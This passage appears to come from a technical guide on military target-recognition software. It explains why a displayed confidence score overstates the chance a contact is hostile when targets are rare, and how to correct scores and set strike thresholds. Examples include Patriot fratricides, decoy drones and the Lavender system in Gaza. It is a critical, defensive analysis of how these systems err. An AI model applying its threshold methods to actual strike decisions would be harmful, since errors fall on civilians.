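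### Three gaps between 95% on the screen and a 95% chance of hostility

**The score may be uncalibrated.** In the invented test above, identifications with an average score of 0.95 were correct 80% of the time, even on the supplier's own images. The supplier can find this error with a reliability diagram and can often reduce it with temperature scaling.

**The score may be calibrated for a population with many more targets than the system will meet in use.** Suttorp and colleagues' test set had 73 frames with a drone for every frame without one. The combined system reported a drone in 95% of the frames that had one and 31% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 3. Because almost every frame had a drone, 99.6% of its reports were right. Suttorp and colleagues warn that on such data a model that is confidently correct most of the time will look well calibrated by construction. If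 one frame in 100 contained a drone, about 3% of the system's reports would be right at the same detection and false alarm rates.

The same applies to a target recognition score. If a supplier calibrated it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts, a score of 95% in the running example would fall to about 9% after the correction for prevalence in the next section. *Definitions and Performance Measures* recommends that developers report the proportions they assumed in training and scoring along with the results. Designers need those proportions to make the correction.

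**The score may refer to a type of object, whatever its allegiance or condition.** Suppose the software labels 100 contacts on an old battlefield as tanks at 95%, and 95 of them really are tanks. If 40 of those are burnt-out wrecks and 15 belong to friendly forces, only 40 of the 100 contacts are working hostile tanks. A perfect classifier would barely raise that share, to 40 of 95. Captured vehicles make hostile tanks even harder to identify, because a tank of a friendly type may have an enemy crew.

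Calibrating the score on images labelled "tank" doesn't show whether a tank is hostile. The chance that a contact is hostile is roughly the chance that it is a tank multiplied by the share of tanks in that place that are hostile. That share has to come from intelligence, radio identification or watching whether the vehicle moves. Decoys can also make the estimated chance that a contact is a tank wrong. A good inflatable tank scores like a real one, so if the supplier's test had no decoys, its calibration doesn't show how reliable the score is against an enemy who uses them.

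### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. It then had to find several missiles seen from almost directly overhead, using data from another sensor. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, Simpson said, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

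Simpson's case does not support the argument that most alerts are false because targets are rare, though people making that argument often use it. The second scene had several missiles where the first had one, and the view had also changed. Simpson did not say how the testers calculated either percentage.

The rarity of missiles could also have produced these two numbers. Suppose a program is perfectly calibrated on equal numbers of missiles and harmless objects, so that 90% of contacts scored 0.9 are missiles. If the program is then used with the same sensor and the same kinds of objects, but in a place with 27 harmless objects for every missile, the odds that a contact scored 0.9 is a missile fall from 9:1 to 9:27, and only 25% of those contacts are missiles.

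To tell the two faults apart, a tester needs labelled images from the new sensor, with the same proportion of targets as the original test. If contacts scored 0.9 are again right about 90% of the time, the scores still work and the targets were rarer. If they are still right only 25% of the time, the new conditions have made the scores unreliable.

Testers can detect a severe fault sooner from the hit rate. Adding harmless objects to a scene cannot change the share of missiles that trigger an alert, so a fall in the hit rate points to the sensor, the angle or the missiles themselves. A few missiles are enough to reveal a large fall. If each missile is an independent trial, a program with a true hit rate of 90% would find three or fewer of ten missiles less than once in 100,000 tests. A steady hit rate is weaker evidence, because unfamiliar rooftops or rocks could raise the false-alarm rate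 while the program still found every missile. The tester therefore also has to measure the false-alarm rate on the new images.

Both faults can occur at once, and they need different remedies. If the scores don't work under the new sensor, fixing them takes new labelled images and usually retraining. Correcting the scores for how rare the targets are is worthwhile only if they work under that sensor.

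## Estimating prevalence and correcting the score for it

Correcting a score for how rare targets are requires an estimate of their prevalence where the system is operating, which no sensor measures directly. Prevalence is the share of some population that are targets, so anyone estimating it has to define that population first.

### Choosing the reference population

Suppose the 10,000 contacts in the running example are all the vehicles the sensor picks up in a province in one day, and the software performs equally well everywhere. Intelligence officers know of a depot that the enemy uses. Of the 200 vehicles that leave it that day, 40 are hostile.

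| Reference population | Contacts | Hostile | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles leaving the depot | 200 | 40 | 36 | 3 | 92% |
| All other vehicles | 9,800 | 10 | 9 | 196 | 4% |
| Whole province | 10,000 | 50 | 45 | 199 | 18% |

The 18% figure is correct for the province as a whole but badly wrong for both groups within it. An operator who applied it to every alert would trust alerts about vehicles from the depot too little and other alerts too much.

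A narrower population gives a more useful answer only if someone can estimate the prevalence within it. "Vehicles that left the depot after midnight towing something" might describe six vehicles, too few for a meaningful estimate. The false-alarm rate may also differ between groups, since harmless trucks near a military depot probably look more like targets than farm traffic does. The group also has to be defined by information the software has not already used. If an analyst narrows the population to "vehicles that look military" after seeing an alert, the vehicle's appearance counts twice, once in the score and once in the prevalence.

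In *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, George, Banerjee and Moore (2018) imagined a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, first over Kiev and then over New York. An operator who accepted both readings would report an 80% chance of bombers over New York. Rejecting every surprising reading would defeat the purpose of having a sensor. The operator could instead adjust the confidence, and George and colleagues suggested 90% for Kiev and 0.01% for New York.

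Those two figures were illustrations, but the base rates they imply can be calculated with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If the 80% came from a test with equal numbers of bombers and other aircraft, the reading multiplies the odds of a bomber by four. The answer of 90% over Kiev then implies that about 69% of the aircraft there were bombers, and the answer for New York implies that about one in 40,000 were.

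George and colleagues also tried the idea on 82,000 labelled photographs of everyday scenes. They took a picture of a dog beside a blurred object and assumed that the sensor data fit a dog, a cat and a pair of skis equally well. Their model gave a 22% chance that the object was skis when it used the mix of objects in all the photographs, 0.65% when it used only the animal photographs and 64% when it used only the sports ones.

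The method gives context less influence as the sensor's reported confidence rises, on the reasoning that people also trust a clear sight of something unexpected. This is sound if the reported confidence is accurate, but it is a weakness for target recognition when the confidence is wrong. If a network scored a combine harvester as a tank at 99%, most of the error would remain after context was taken into account.

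### Three ways to estimate it

Cazares points out that prevalence doesn't depend on the detector, so managers can estimate it from historical data or intelligence tips before they have a working system. An analyst can estimate it from intelligence by dividing the number of hostile vehicles thought to be in the area by the number of contacts in the software's log.

Unlike the log, the count of hostile vehicles is often unreliable. After the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, official Israeli estimates put Iran's missile launchers at 200 to 250 and the share destroyed at 50–60%. The news site The Insider reported that visual evidence confirmed only 60 losses and that one other estimate put them at 20. So between 80 and 230 launchers could have remained. If a sensor with software as good as that in the running example had searched for them among 40,000 contacts, between 8% and 21% of its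 alerts would have been real.

The count also has to include only what the sensor can see. A launcher in a tunnel is hostile but isn't a contact, so including it makes the prevalence estimate too high.

Analysts can estimate prevalence by drawing a random sample from all the contacts the software assessed, including those that triggered no alert, and identifying each one by hand. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a sample of 1,000 should contain about five hostile vehicles. If it contains exactly five, the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16% to 1.2%, which would put the share of real alerts anywhere from 7% to 35%.

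Splitting the sample between contacts with and without an alert gives a more precise estimate for nearly the same work. In the running example, analysts could check all 244 alerts, finding 45 hostile vehicles, and 1,000 of the 9,756 contacts without an alert, where they would most likely find none. If they did find none, then by the rule of three used earlier for false alarms, no more than about 0.3% of the contacts without an alert would be hostile, or 29 vehicles. The total would be between 45 and 74, a prevalence of 0.45% to 0.74%.

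The checkers make mistakes as well. Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 contacts includes five hostile vehicles. If the checkers identify all five but wrongly call 1% of the harmless contacts hostile, they will count about 15 hostile vehicles and overestimate the prevalence threefold. They need better evidence than the software had, such as a sharper image or several hours of watching where the vehicle goes.

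**Working back from the alert rate.** The third method needs no labels from the field. It starts from the alert rate, the share of contacts that trigger an alert, and rearranges the earlier formula for that share:

prevalence = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, 244 alerts from 10,000 contacts make an alert rate of 2.44%, so the prevalence is (0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%. This is correct, but it depends on a difference of only 0.44 percentage points between the measured alert rate and the measured false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the 244 alerts and the hit rate fixed and varies only the true false-alarm rate.

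| True false-alarm rate | Prevalence | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.84% | 31% |
| 2.0% | 0.50% | 18% |
| 2.3% | 0.16% | 6% |
| 2.5% | below zero | impossible |

A supplier would have to test about 8,400 harmless contacts to estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% to within 0.3 percentage points. With two false alarms in 100 tests, the supplier could not rule out a rate of 0.3% or 6%. Even if the rate were exactly 2%, the number of alerts in 10,000 contacts would vary enough by chance to give prevalence estimates from about 0.2% to 0.8%. Scanning more contacts reduces the error from chance but not the error in the false-alarm rate.

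The method works much better where targets are common. At the depot, where 19.6% of vehicles trigger an alert, using 2.3% instead of 2% as the false-alarm rate changes the estimated prevalence only from 20% to 19.7%.

Each method can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three when targets are rare, so the designer should estimate prevalence as a range and carry both ends through every later calculation. Agreement between the methods is some evidence that the estimate is sound, because they fail for different reasons. An intelligence count is wrong when the enemy hides or moves vehicles, and the alert-rate method is wrong when the false-alarm rate has changed.

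### How prevalence moves

A prevalence estimate goes out of date as soon as the fighting changes what is on the ground. Suppose strikes destroy 30 of the 50 hostile vehicles and the wrecks stay in place. The software alerts on 18 of the 20 surviving vehicles, 27 of the 30 wrecks and the same 199 harmless contacts as before. The operator still receives 244 alerts with much the same scores, but the share that are live hostile vehicles has fallen from 18% to 7%. The alert-rate formula still gives a prevalence of 0.5%, although the true figure is now 0.2%.

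Civilians who return after a battle add harmless vehicles. If their number doubles, the software raises 398 false alerts along with the same 45 real ones, so about 10% of its alerts are real.

Decoys let an enemy change the proportions on purpose. Russia sends unarmed drones towards Ukraine alongside its Shahed-type attack drones to use up air defences. Some of the decoys are foam Gerberas that carry a Luneburg lens, a device that strengthens a radar echo so that a small drone resembles a larger one. The published shares vary with the date and with who is counting:

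- In February 2025 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the mix at half attack drones and half decoys, according to Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*.
- For December 2025, Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were attack drones. That makes 40% decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, had the same total for the month and put the decoys at 38%.
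- In February 2026 about 63% of 5,059 drones were of the Shahed type and most of the others were decoys, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

If a radar detected every drone but couldn't tell armed ones from unarmed ones, and so called them all armed, it would have been right 50% of the time in one month and about 63% in another, only because Russia had changed the mix of drones it launched.

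Decoys on the ground are also cheap. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes inflatable tanks, aircraft and air defence systems on sale in China and Russia, with some of the aircraft priced at a few hundred dollars. One manufacturer advertises models that copy the heat and radio signatures of the real equipment. Nobody knows how many are in the field. Russia imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of goods under the customs code for these decoys, but it also includes sports and tourism equipment.

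Adding 100 realistic inflatable decoys to the running example triggers 90 more alerts and lowers the share of alerts that are real from 18% to 13%. The enemy can lower it further by hiding the real vehicles. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported in December 2026 that Russian troops leave dummy launchers in plain view near well-concealed working ones. If only 20 of the 50 hostile vehicles in the example were visible and the decoys remained, 6% of alerts would be real.

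The effect of decoys on recognition software in practice is less clear than these sums suggest. Maurin (2026), a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a company that makes decoys, writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that he has proposed the effect on automated classifiers but not observed it. He adds that a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake can learn to recognise it. An inflatable may therefore work well for a few weeks and then badly.

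### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Prevalence was far lower for the Patriot missile crews in Iraq than in any of these examples, with nine enemy ballistic missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties. They engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The crews also fired on two coalition aircraft. SpaceNews identifies these as a British Tornado, whose two crew members died, and a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died the following week. Between the two shootdowns, a battery locked on to an American F-16.

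If the batteries fired at nothing else, nine of their 11 targets were hostile, a predictive value of 82%. That would have met an 80% requirement, even though the batteries killed three allied airmen.

The errors were also extremely rare by the developer's measure. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. Counting every chance that any of 60 units had to observe any sortie puts the rate for the same two shootdowns below one in a million. The expected number of fatal errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of objects scanned.

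To keep the chance of a wrongful shootdown to one in ten in a campaign of that size, the error rate would have to be about one in 410,000 sorties. By the rule of three, showing that the system met that rate would take about 1.2 million sorties without an error, or 30 such campaigns. A weapon's predictive value therefore needs to be reported with the number of wrongful engagements expected in a month of operations.

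Prevalence also varied by the hour and by type of threat. During a heavy missile attack, a large share of the fast objects on the radar were hostile, but at other times almost none were. The software had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, yet all nine genuine engagements were of ballistic missiles.

The board blamed weak links to other radars and poor identification radios, whose failings many training exercises had already exposed. It also blamed operating rules, displays and software that were poorly suited to the conditions, and it wanted crews to have more control. The incidents involved complex chains of failures, and the board often had too little data to establish exact causes, so nobody can say how many of the deaths a better estimate of prevalence would have prevented.

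Two of the proposed remedies would have supplied an estimate of prevalence. The board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and a corridor is in effect a reference population with almost no enemy missiles in it. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons inspector at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell the crews which aircraft were likely to be overhead.

Human pilots make the same kind of mistake. In March 2026 three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* later relayed a newspaper report, which it could not confirm, that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down.

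### Correcting a single score

With a prevalence in hand, a designer can correct the score beside each contact. The calculation starts from a calibrated score, one that matched outcomes on the supplier's test set. The odds behind such a score have two parts:

score odds = likelihood ratio of the score × odds of a target in the test set

Here the likelihood ratio measures how much more often that score turns up among targets than among other contacts. It belongs to the software and the sensor. The odds of a target belong to the test set, so the designer divides them out and puts the local odds in their place:

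corrected odds = score odds × (local odds of a target ÷ odds of a target in the test set)

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adapting classifiers to new conditions, calls this correction the Prior Probability Adjuster. In a balanced test set the odds of a target are 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are the score odds multiplied by the local odds. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.5% the local odds are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are 19 to 199, and the chance that the contact is a target is 19 in 218, or about 9%. A score of 0.995 means odds of 199 to 1, so at the same prevalence the corrected odds are 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

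| Score on a balanced test set | 0.1% prevalence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 2% | 9% | 16% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 33% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 0.995 | 17% | 50% | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 83% | 91% | 98% | 99.6% |

At 0.5% prevalence, a contact has at least an even chance of being a target only if its score is between 0.995 and 1. A screen that rounds to whole percentages shows all these scores as 100%. The calibration has to be accurate to the third decimal place in this range, where a supplier's test set probably has very few images.

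Within one area, the correction never changes the order of the contacts, because a higher score always gives a higher corrected score. It therefore can't help the software separate targets from harmless vehicles. It can, however, change the order of contacts from different areas. A vehicle leaving the depot with a score of 0.80, where the prevalence is 20%, has a 50% chance of being hostile, while one that scores 0.99 in a district with a prevalence of 0.1% has a 9% chance. An analyst working down a list of uncorrected scores would check the second vehicle first, even though it is less likely to be hostile.

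The test set's proportions matter just as much. The anti-drone system described earlier had a test set with 73 drone frames for every empty one. If its scores were calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.95 would mean odds of 19 to 1 that the frame contained a drone, compared with 73 to 1 for a frame picked at random from the test set. The image would therefore be evidence against a drone. In a balanced set of frames, the same image would have about a 21% chance of containing one.

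An error in the estimated prevalence carries over to the corrected score. Across the alert-rate table's prevalence range of 0.16% to 0.84%, a score of 0.95 corrects to between 3% and 14%. That whole range is far below 95%, so even a poor estimate of prevalence removes most of the error in the uncorrected score. The prevalence also has to be for the same class as the score, so a score for "tank" needs the prevalence of all tanks, hostile or not.

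### Estimating the change from unlabelled data

A unit in a new area has thousands of scored contacts but no labels. Statisticians call a change in class proportions prior shift or label shift, and they have methods for measuring it from scores alone. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) names two dominant approaches.

The first extends the alert-rate formula to many classes by using a confusion matrix, a table of how often the software gives each label to each true type. If analysts know that the software labels 5% of trucks as tanks and 10% of tanks as trucks, they can work back from the label counts in the field to the mix of vehicles that would have produced them.

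The second, called expectation-maximisation, uses the scores themselves. It starts with an estimate of the prevalence, corrects every score for that estimate, averages the corrected scores to get a better estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a sensor picks up 1,000 contacts and the software's scores are calibrated on a balanced test set. Twenty contacts score 0.99, 80 score 0.5 and 900 score 0.1. The average score is 0.15, so the first estimate of prevalence is 15%. Correcting the scores for that prevalence lowers their average to 4.8%, which becomes the next estimate. Repeating the correction gives 2.6%, then 1.9%, and the estimate settles at about 1.4%. At that prevalence, each contact that scored 0.99 has about a 59% chance of being a target.

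This method depends heavily on calibration, because it treats each score as a true probability. If the 900 low scores should have been 0.05, the estimate would be wrong from the first round.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes a third approach, which updates the prevalence one contact at a time, and reports that it consistently beat expectation-maximisation. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs of everyday objects, with no class nearly as rare as one in 200. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) deals with proportions that keep changing, which is closer to the situation on a moving front. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) found that adding a suitable starting assumption about the proportions improved estimates, but this was for mixes in which every class has a reasonable share.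 None of these results is strong evidence about a target that makes up one in 200 contacts.

### When the harmless contacts have changed

All of these methods assume that each class still looks the way it did in the test and that only the proportions have changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the adjusted count, its name for the alert-rate method, works in that case because the hit rate and false-alarm rate from the test still hold. In the field, these rates often differ from those in the test.

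Suppose the harvest begins and combine harvesters raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.3%. The prevalence is still 0.5%, but the alert rate rises to 2.74%, and the formula, still using 2%, gives a prevalence of 0.84%. It has counted the extra false alarms as targets. If the software then corrects its scores automatically, it will rate every contact in the area as more likely to be a target, and a score of 0.95 will correspond to a 14% chance of a real target instead of 9%.

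A designer can catch some of these failures by running the calculation at two thresholds. In the running example, the stricter threshold has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and both thresholds give a prevalence of 0.5%. If the harvesters score high enough to pass the loose threshold but not the strict one, the estimates become 0.84% and 0.5%. This disagreement means the harmless contacts no longer look as they did in the test.

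This check does not detect good decoys. The 100 inflatables in the earlier example trigger alerts at the same rate as real tanks at either threshold, so both calculations give a prevalence of 1.5%. That is the correct share for things that look like tanks, but three times the share of real tanks. Only evidence from outside the image, such as a vehicle's movements, radio traffic or an inspection after a strike, can distinguish the inflatables from real tanks, and regular audits of alerts would have to collect it.

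A type of contact can also go from harmless to dangerous while looking the same and being just as common. Rushton (2026) reports in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* that in November 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence described a new version of the Gerbera that carries a 25 kg warhead and flies up to 1,200 km. *Shift Happens* lists this kind of change, called concept shift, separately from prior shift. If software had learned that a Gerbera is harmless, correcting for prevalence would not fix the error, because the label is wrong. Someone has to find out which Gerberas are armed, then retrain the software if its sensor can tell them apart, or treat them all as armed if it can't.

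## Setting the threshold and confirming detections with a second look

A corrected score estimates how likely a contact is to be hostile. Someone still has to set the threshold for responding, and the right threshold depends on the response. Having an analyst examine a picture takes a few minutes, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a family's truck. A system therefore needs a low threshold for cueing a closer look and a much higher one for allowing a strike.

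Cazares separates the two by renaming the output. In her cargo example, the first machine's alarm means "maybe threat" instead of "threat", and its only effect is to send the item to a second machine. The 244 alerts in the running example can also be treated as cues for a second look.

### Pricing the two mistakes

Decision theory offers a rule for where to put the higher threshold. Striking a harmless contact has a cost, and so does leaving a hostile one alone. If p is the chance that the contact is hostile, striking costs (1 − p) × the cost of a wrong strike on average, and holding back costs p × the cost of leaving a hostile contact. Striking is the cheaper choice only when

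p > cost of a wrong strike ÷ (cost of a wrong strike + cost of leaving a hostile contact)

Suppose a commander judges that destroying a civilian truck is 19 times as bad as letting a hostile one go. The threshold for acting is then a 19 ÷ 20, or 95%, chance that the contact is hostile. Every alert in the running example falls well below that. Even a score that corresponds to a 99.9% chance of being hostile on a balanced test set corresponds to only an 83% chance at a prevalence of 0.5%.

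By the same reasoning, the threshold for a closer look is far lower. If a look takes an analyst ten minutes, and missing a hostile vehicle is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes of an analyst's time, any contact with more than a 1% chance of being hostile is worth a look.

The rule also works in reverse, because every threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to leave a hostile vehicle compared with destroying a harmless one. A unit that struck on every alert in the running example would destroy 45 hostile vehicles and 199 harmless ones. That makes sense only if leaving one hostile vehicle is more than four times as bad as destroying a harmless one. Few commanders would sign such a statement, but choosing a threshold can commit them to it without anyone writing it down. Cazares asks for "a frank assessment of the costs", including the intangible ones, before anyone sets a system's requirements.

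The simple rule leaves out two things that usually raise the threshold. First, it assumes that a correct strike harms nobody else. If every strike also harms bystanders, that harm is added to the harm of a wrong strike in the numerator of the fraction. When a wrong strike counts as 19 and leaving a hostile vehicle counts as 1, bystander harm of 0.5 raises the threshold from 95% to 97.5%. Bystander harm of 1 raises it to 100%, so no amount of certainty about the target would justify the strike.

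The rule also applies to a choice between striking now and leaving the contact for good. If a drone can follow the vehicle for another hour, the loss from holding fire is much smaller. Reducing that loss from 1 to 0.1 raises the threshold from 95% to 99.5%.

### The legal duty in case of doubt

The law gives no such number. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt" but does not define how much doubt counts. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, an article prompted by the SKYNET reports, describes how widely interpretations of this duty differ. In its Law of War Manual in 2016, the US Defense Department rejected any legal presumption of civilian status because it might demand more certainty than war allows, and told commanders to decide in good faith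 on the information they had. It has since revised that passage. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted that many states had objected to a strict reading, and concluded that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack".

The cost rule sets a lower threshold for a more valuable target. If leaving a missile launcher alone were as bad as destroying a civilian truck, a 50% chance that the object is a launcher would be enough to attack. The Protocol's duty in cases of doubt includes no such trade-off. A target's value matters in law at a separate step, proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A designer can therefore use the cost rule to show that a threshold is too low, but not that it is high enough to be lawful.

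The software's category may also differ from the legal one. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Even a perfectly calibrated 99% probability of membership would therefore not settle whether the person can lawfully be targeted.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions, and the 2016 manual let commanders weigh a precaution's likely humanitarian benefit against the time and money it would take. The predictive value helps estimate that benefit. If a ten-minute look catches nine in ten false alerts, it spares about 73 harmless vehicles for every 100 alerts in the running example. An operator who believed that 90% of the alerts were real would expect it to spare only nine.

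### What a looser threshold adds

Loosening the threshold from the strict setting to the ordinary one raises the hit rate from 60% to 90%. It also adds false alarms, which are easier to see when the added alerts have their own row.

| Alerts | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Added by the ordinary threshold | 15 | 149 | 9% |
| All alerts at the ordinary threshold | 45 | 199 | 18% |

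The 9% is the marginal predictive value, the share of real alerts among those that a change of threshold adds. If higher scores mean a better chance of a target, this share is always lower than the share among the alerts already on the list, and loosening the threshold further lowers it again. A third setting that caught 48 of the 50 hostile contacts and raised false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones would add three real alerts and 796 false ones.

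Anyone choosing a threshold should compare the number from the cost rule with the marginal share, which is the fraction of alerts just above the threshold that are correct. The average isn't enough, because a list of names or vehicles can be 90% right overall but only half right among its lowest-scoring entries.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) simulated a subway checkpoint where 30 of every 100 bags held a forbidden item. With the system right 80% of the time, a plain "Danger" alarm would mark 24 bags correctly and 14 wrongly, so 63% of its alarms would be real. Splitting the same alarms gives a "Danger" group with 17 real and five false, or 77% real, and a "Warning" group with seven real and nine false, or 44% real. An operator with the plain alarm can't tell which group a bag belongs to.

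### Holding the share of false alerts steady

A designer can choose what share of alerts may be false and set the score threshold to match. Statisticians call that share the false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value. The standard method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, compares the alerts with a set of known harmless contacts.

In the running example, 2% of the harmless contacts in the test triggered an alert at the ordinary threshold, so a scan of 10,000 contacts should produce at most about 200 false alerts. The software raised 244 alerts, so roughly 82% are probably false. At the strict threshold, the same calculation gives 50 out of 80, or 63%. The procedure tightens the threshold until the estimated share of false alerts falls below the level the user chose, such as 10%. It needs no separate estimate of prevalence, because when targets are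 rare, the software raises few alerts beyond the expected false ones.

Setting the threshold requires many harmless test contacts, because very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure with only a few. It also assumes that harmless contacts in the field score like those in the test.

That assumption can fail without any visible sign. Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas (2026), in *Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift*, trained a network to pick out the digit 1 among handwritten digits, then made the test images 10% dimmer. Accuracy stayed at 99%, but the standard procedure let through more false detections than the chosen level allowed. They corrected for this by estimating the distribution of scores for negative items in the new data, then shifting and rescaling all the new scores so that the average and spread of the negatives matched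 those in training. This brought the share of false detections back close to the chosen level.

Results on medical images were more mixed. Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas reduced the share of tumour images in one set from 50% to 31%. A rival method that assumes constant proportions then let through too many false detections, while theirs stayed accurate. Their method was too cautious on the original half-and-half set. It did worst on images of breast tissue, where they suspect the mix of subtypes within each class had changed. A target detector faces the same kind of change when harvesters replace parked cars among the harmless vehicles.

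On the breast tissue images, the rival method looked accurate overall because it was too lenient with one type of tissue and too strict with another, and the two errors cancelled out. The share of false alerts across a whole province can hide the same kind of difference, as in the depot example.

Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas state that their method has no theoretical guarantee. The rarest class in any of their test sets made up 8% of the items, 16 times the prevalence in the running example. The method is reasonable for choosing which contacts to look at, but there is no good case yet for using it to decide which ones to strike.

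### Lavender and the 10% error

The most disputed case of a moving threshold involves scoring people. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as whom they contacted and how often they changed phones, and looked for those traits in everyone else. According to the officers, the army treated the program's output almost as an order in the first weeks of the war, although they knew that about 10% of the people it marked were marked in error.

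The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this. They told the Guardian that they use no AI system that predicts whether a person is a terrorist, that the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In September 2026 the army still said that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

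There is fairly good evidence that the Israeli army had some kind of scoring tool. +972 Magazine obtained a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". The Washington Post reported in December 2024, from its own sources, that Lavender gave people percentage scores. How the army used those scores is much less certain. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, called the facts contentious and said nobody could settle them without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the army used the tools.

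If the officers' account is right, the 10% error rate came from a hand check of a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. Intelligence staff did the check about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender.

The 90% is a predictive value because the checkers started from people the system had marked and counted how many it had marked correctly. The sample was large enough to give a good estimate. If 270 of 300 people were marked correctly, the true share at that moment would plausibly lie between 86% and 93%.

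The 90% figure stopped applying when officers lowered the threshold. One officer, called B. in the investigation, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked, which peaked at 37,000, depended on where they set it. The people added by a lower threshold all have lower scores than anyone in the sample. If the score carries any information, a smaller share of them are militants.

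The published accounts don't give the length of the list when the staff drew the sample, so the size of the effect can only be illustrated with assumed numbers. Suppose the list had 15,000 names, 90% of them militants, and the lower threshold added 22,000 names, half of them militants. Then 24,500 of the 37,000 people would be militants, or 66%, and 12,500 would be wrongly marked, instead of the 3,700 that a 10% error rate implies. The list would stay 90% accurate only if nine in ten of the added people were militants too. B. recalled that when the definition was broader, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

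A fresh sample of only the newly added names would have measured the relevant share, and it would have required the same few hundred checks as the first sample.

Even at the original threshold, the 90% does not show how often a strike would hit a militant, because the staff counted affiliation with Hamas, which also runs ministries. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of its Internal Security Ministry. The investigation does not say what evidence the checkers used. If they looked at the same phone records as the software, they would have tended to repeat its errors.

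The sample also covered names on a list, not the locations needed for strikes. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had passed their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger. If 90% of the names were right and the phone was with the named person 85% of the time, about 77% of strikes would be aimed at a militant.

The score probably can't be read as a probability. Human Rights Watch examined the 2023 lecture and believes it describes Lavender or a tool with the same technology, which learns from labelled examples of suspected members and a large unlabelled population. Such training data contain no confirmed civilians. The software can rank people by resemblance, but turning a rank into a probability requires an estimate from another source of how common militants are in the population.

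According to B., the human check before a strike took about 20 seconds and established only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check removes only wrongly marked women. If four in five of the wrongly marked people in the invented example were men, it would raise the share of militants from 66% to 71%. It would miss the most common error B. described, a phone passing to someone else, whenever the new user was a man. Ben Daniel (2026), in the opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve targets in seconds, a human signature is very little evidence of who is being killed. The calculation above supports his argument for checks like this one.

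### A second machine

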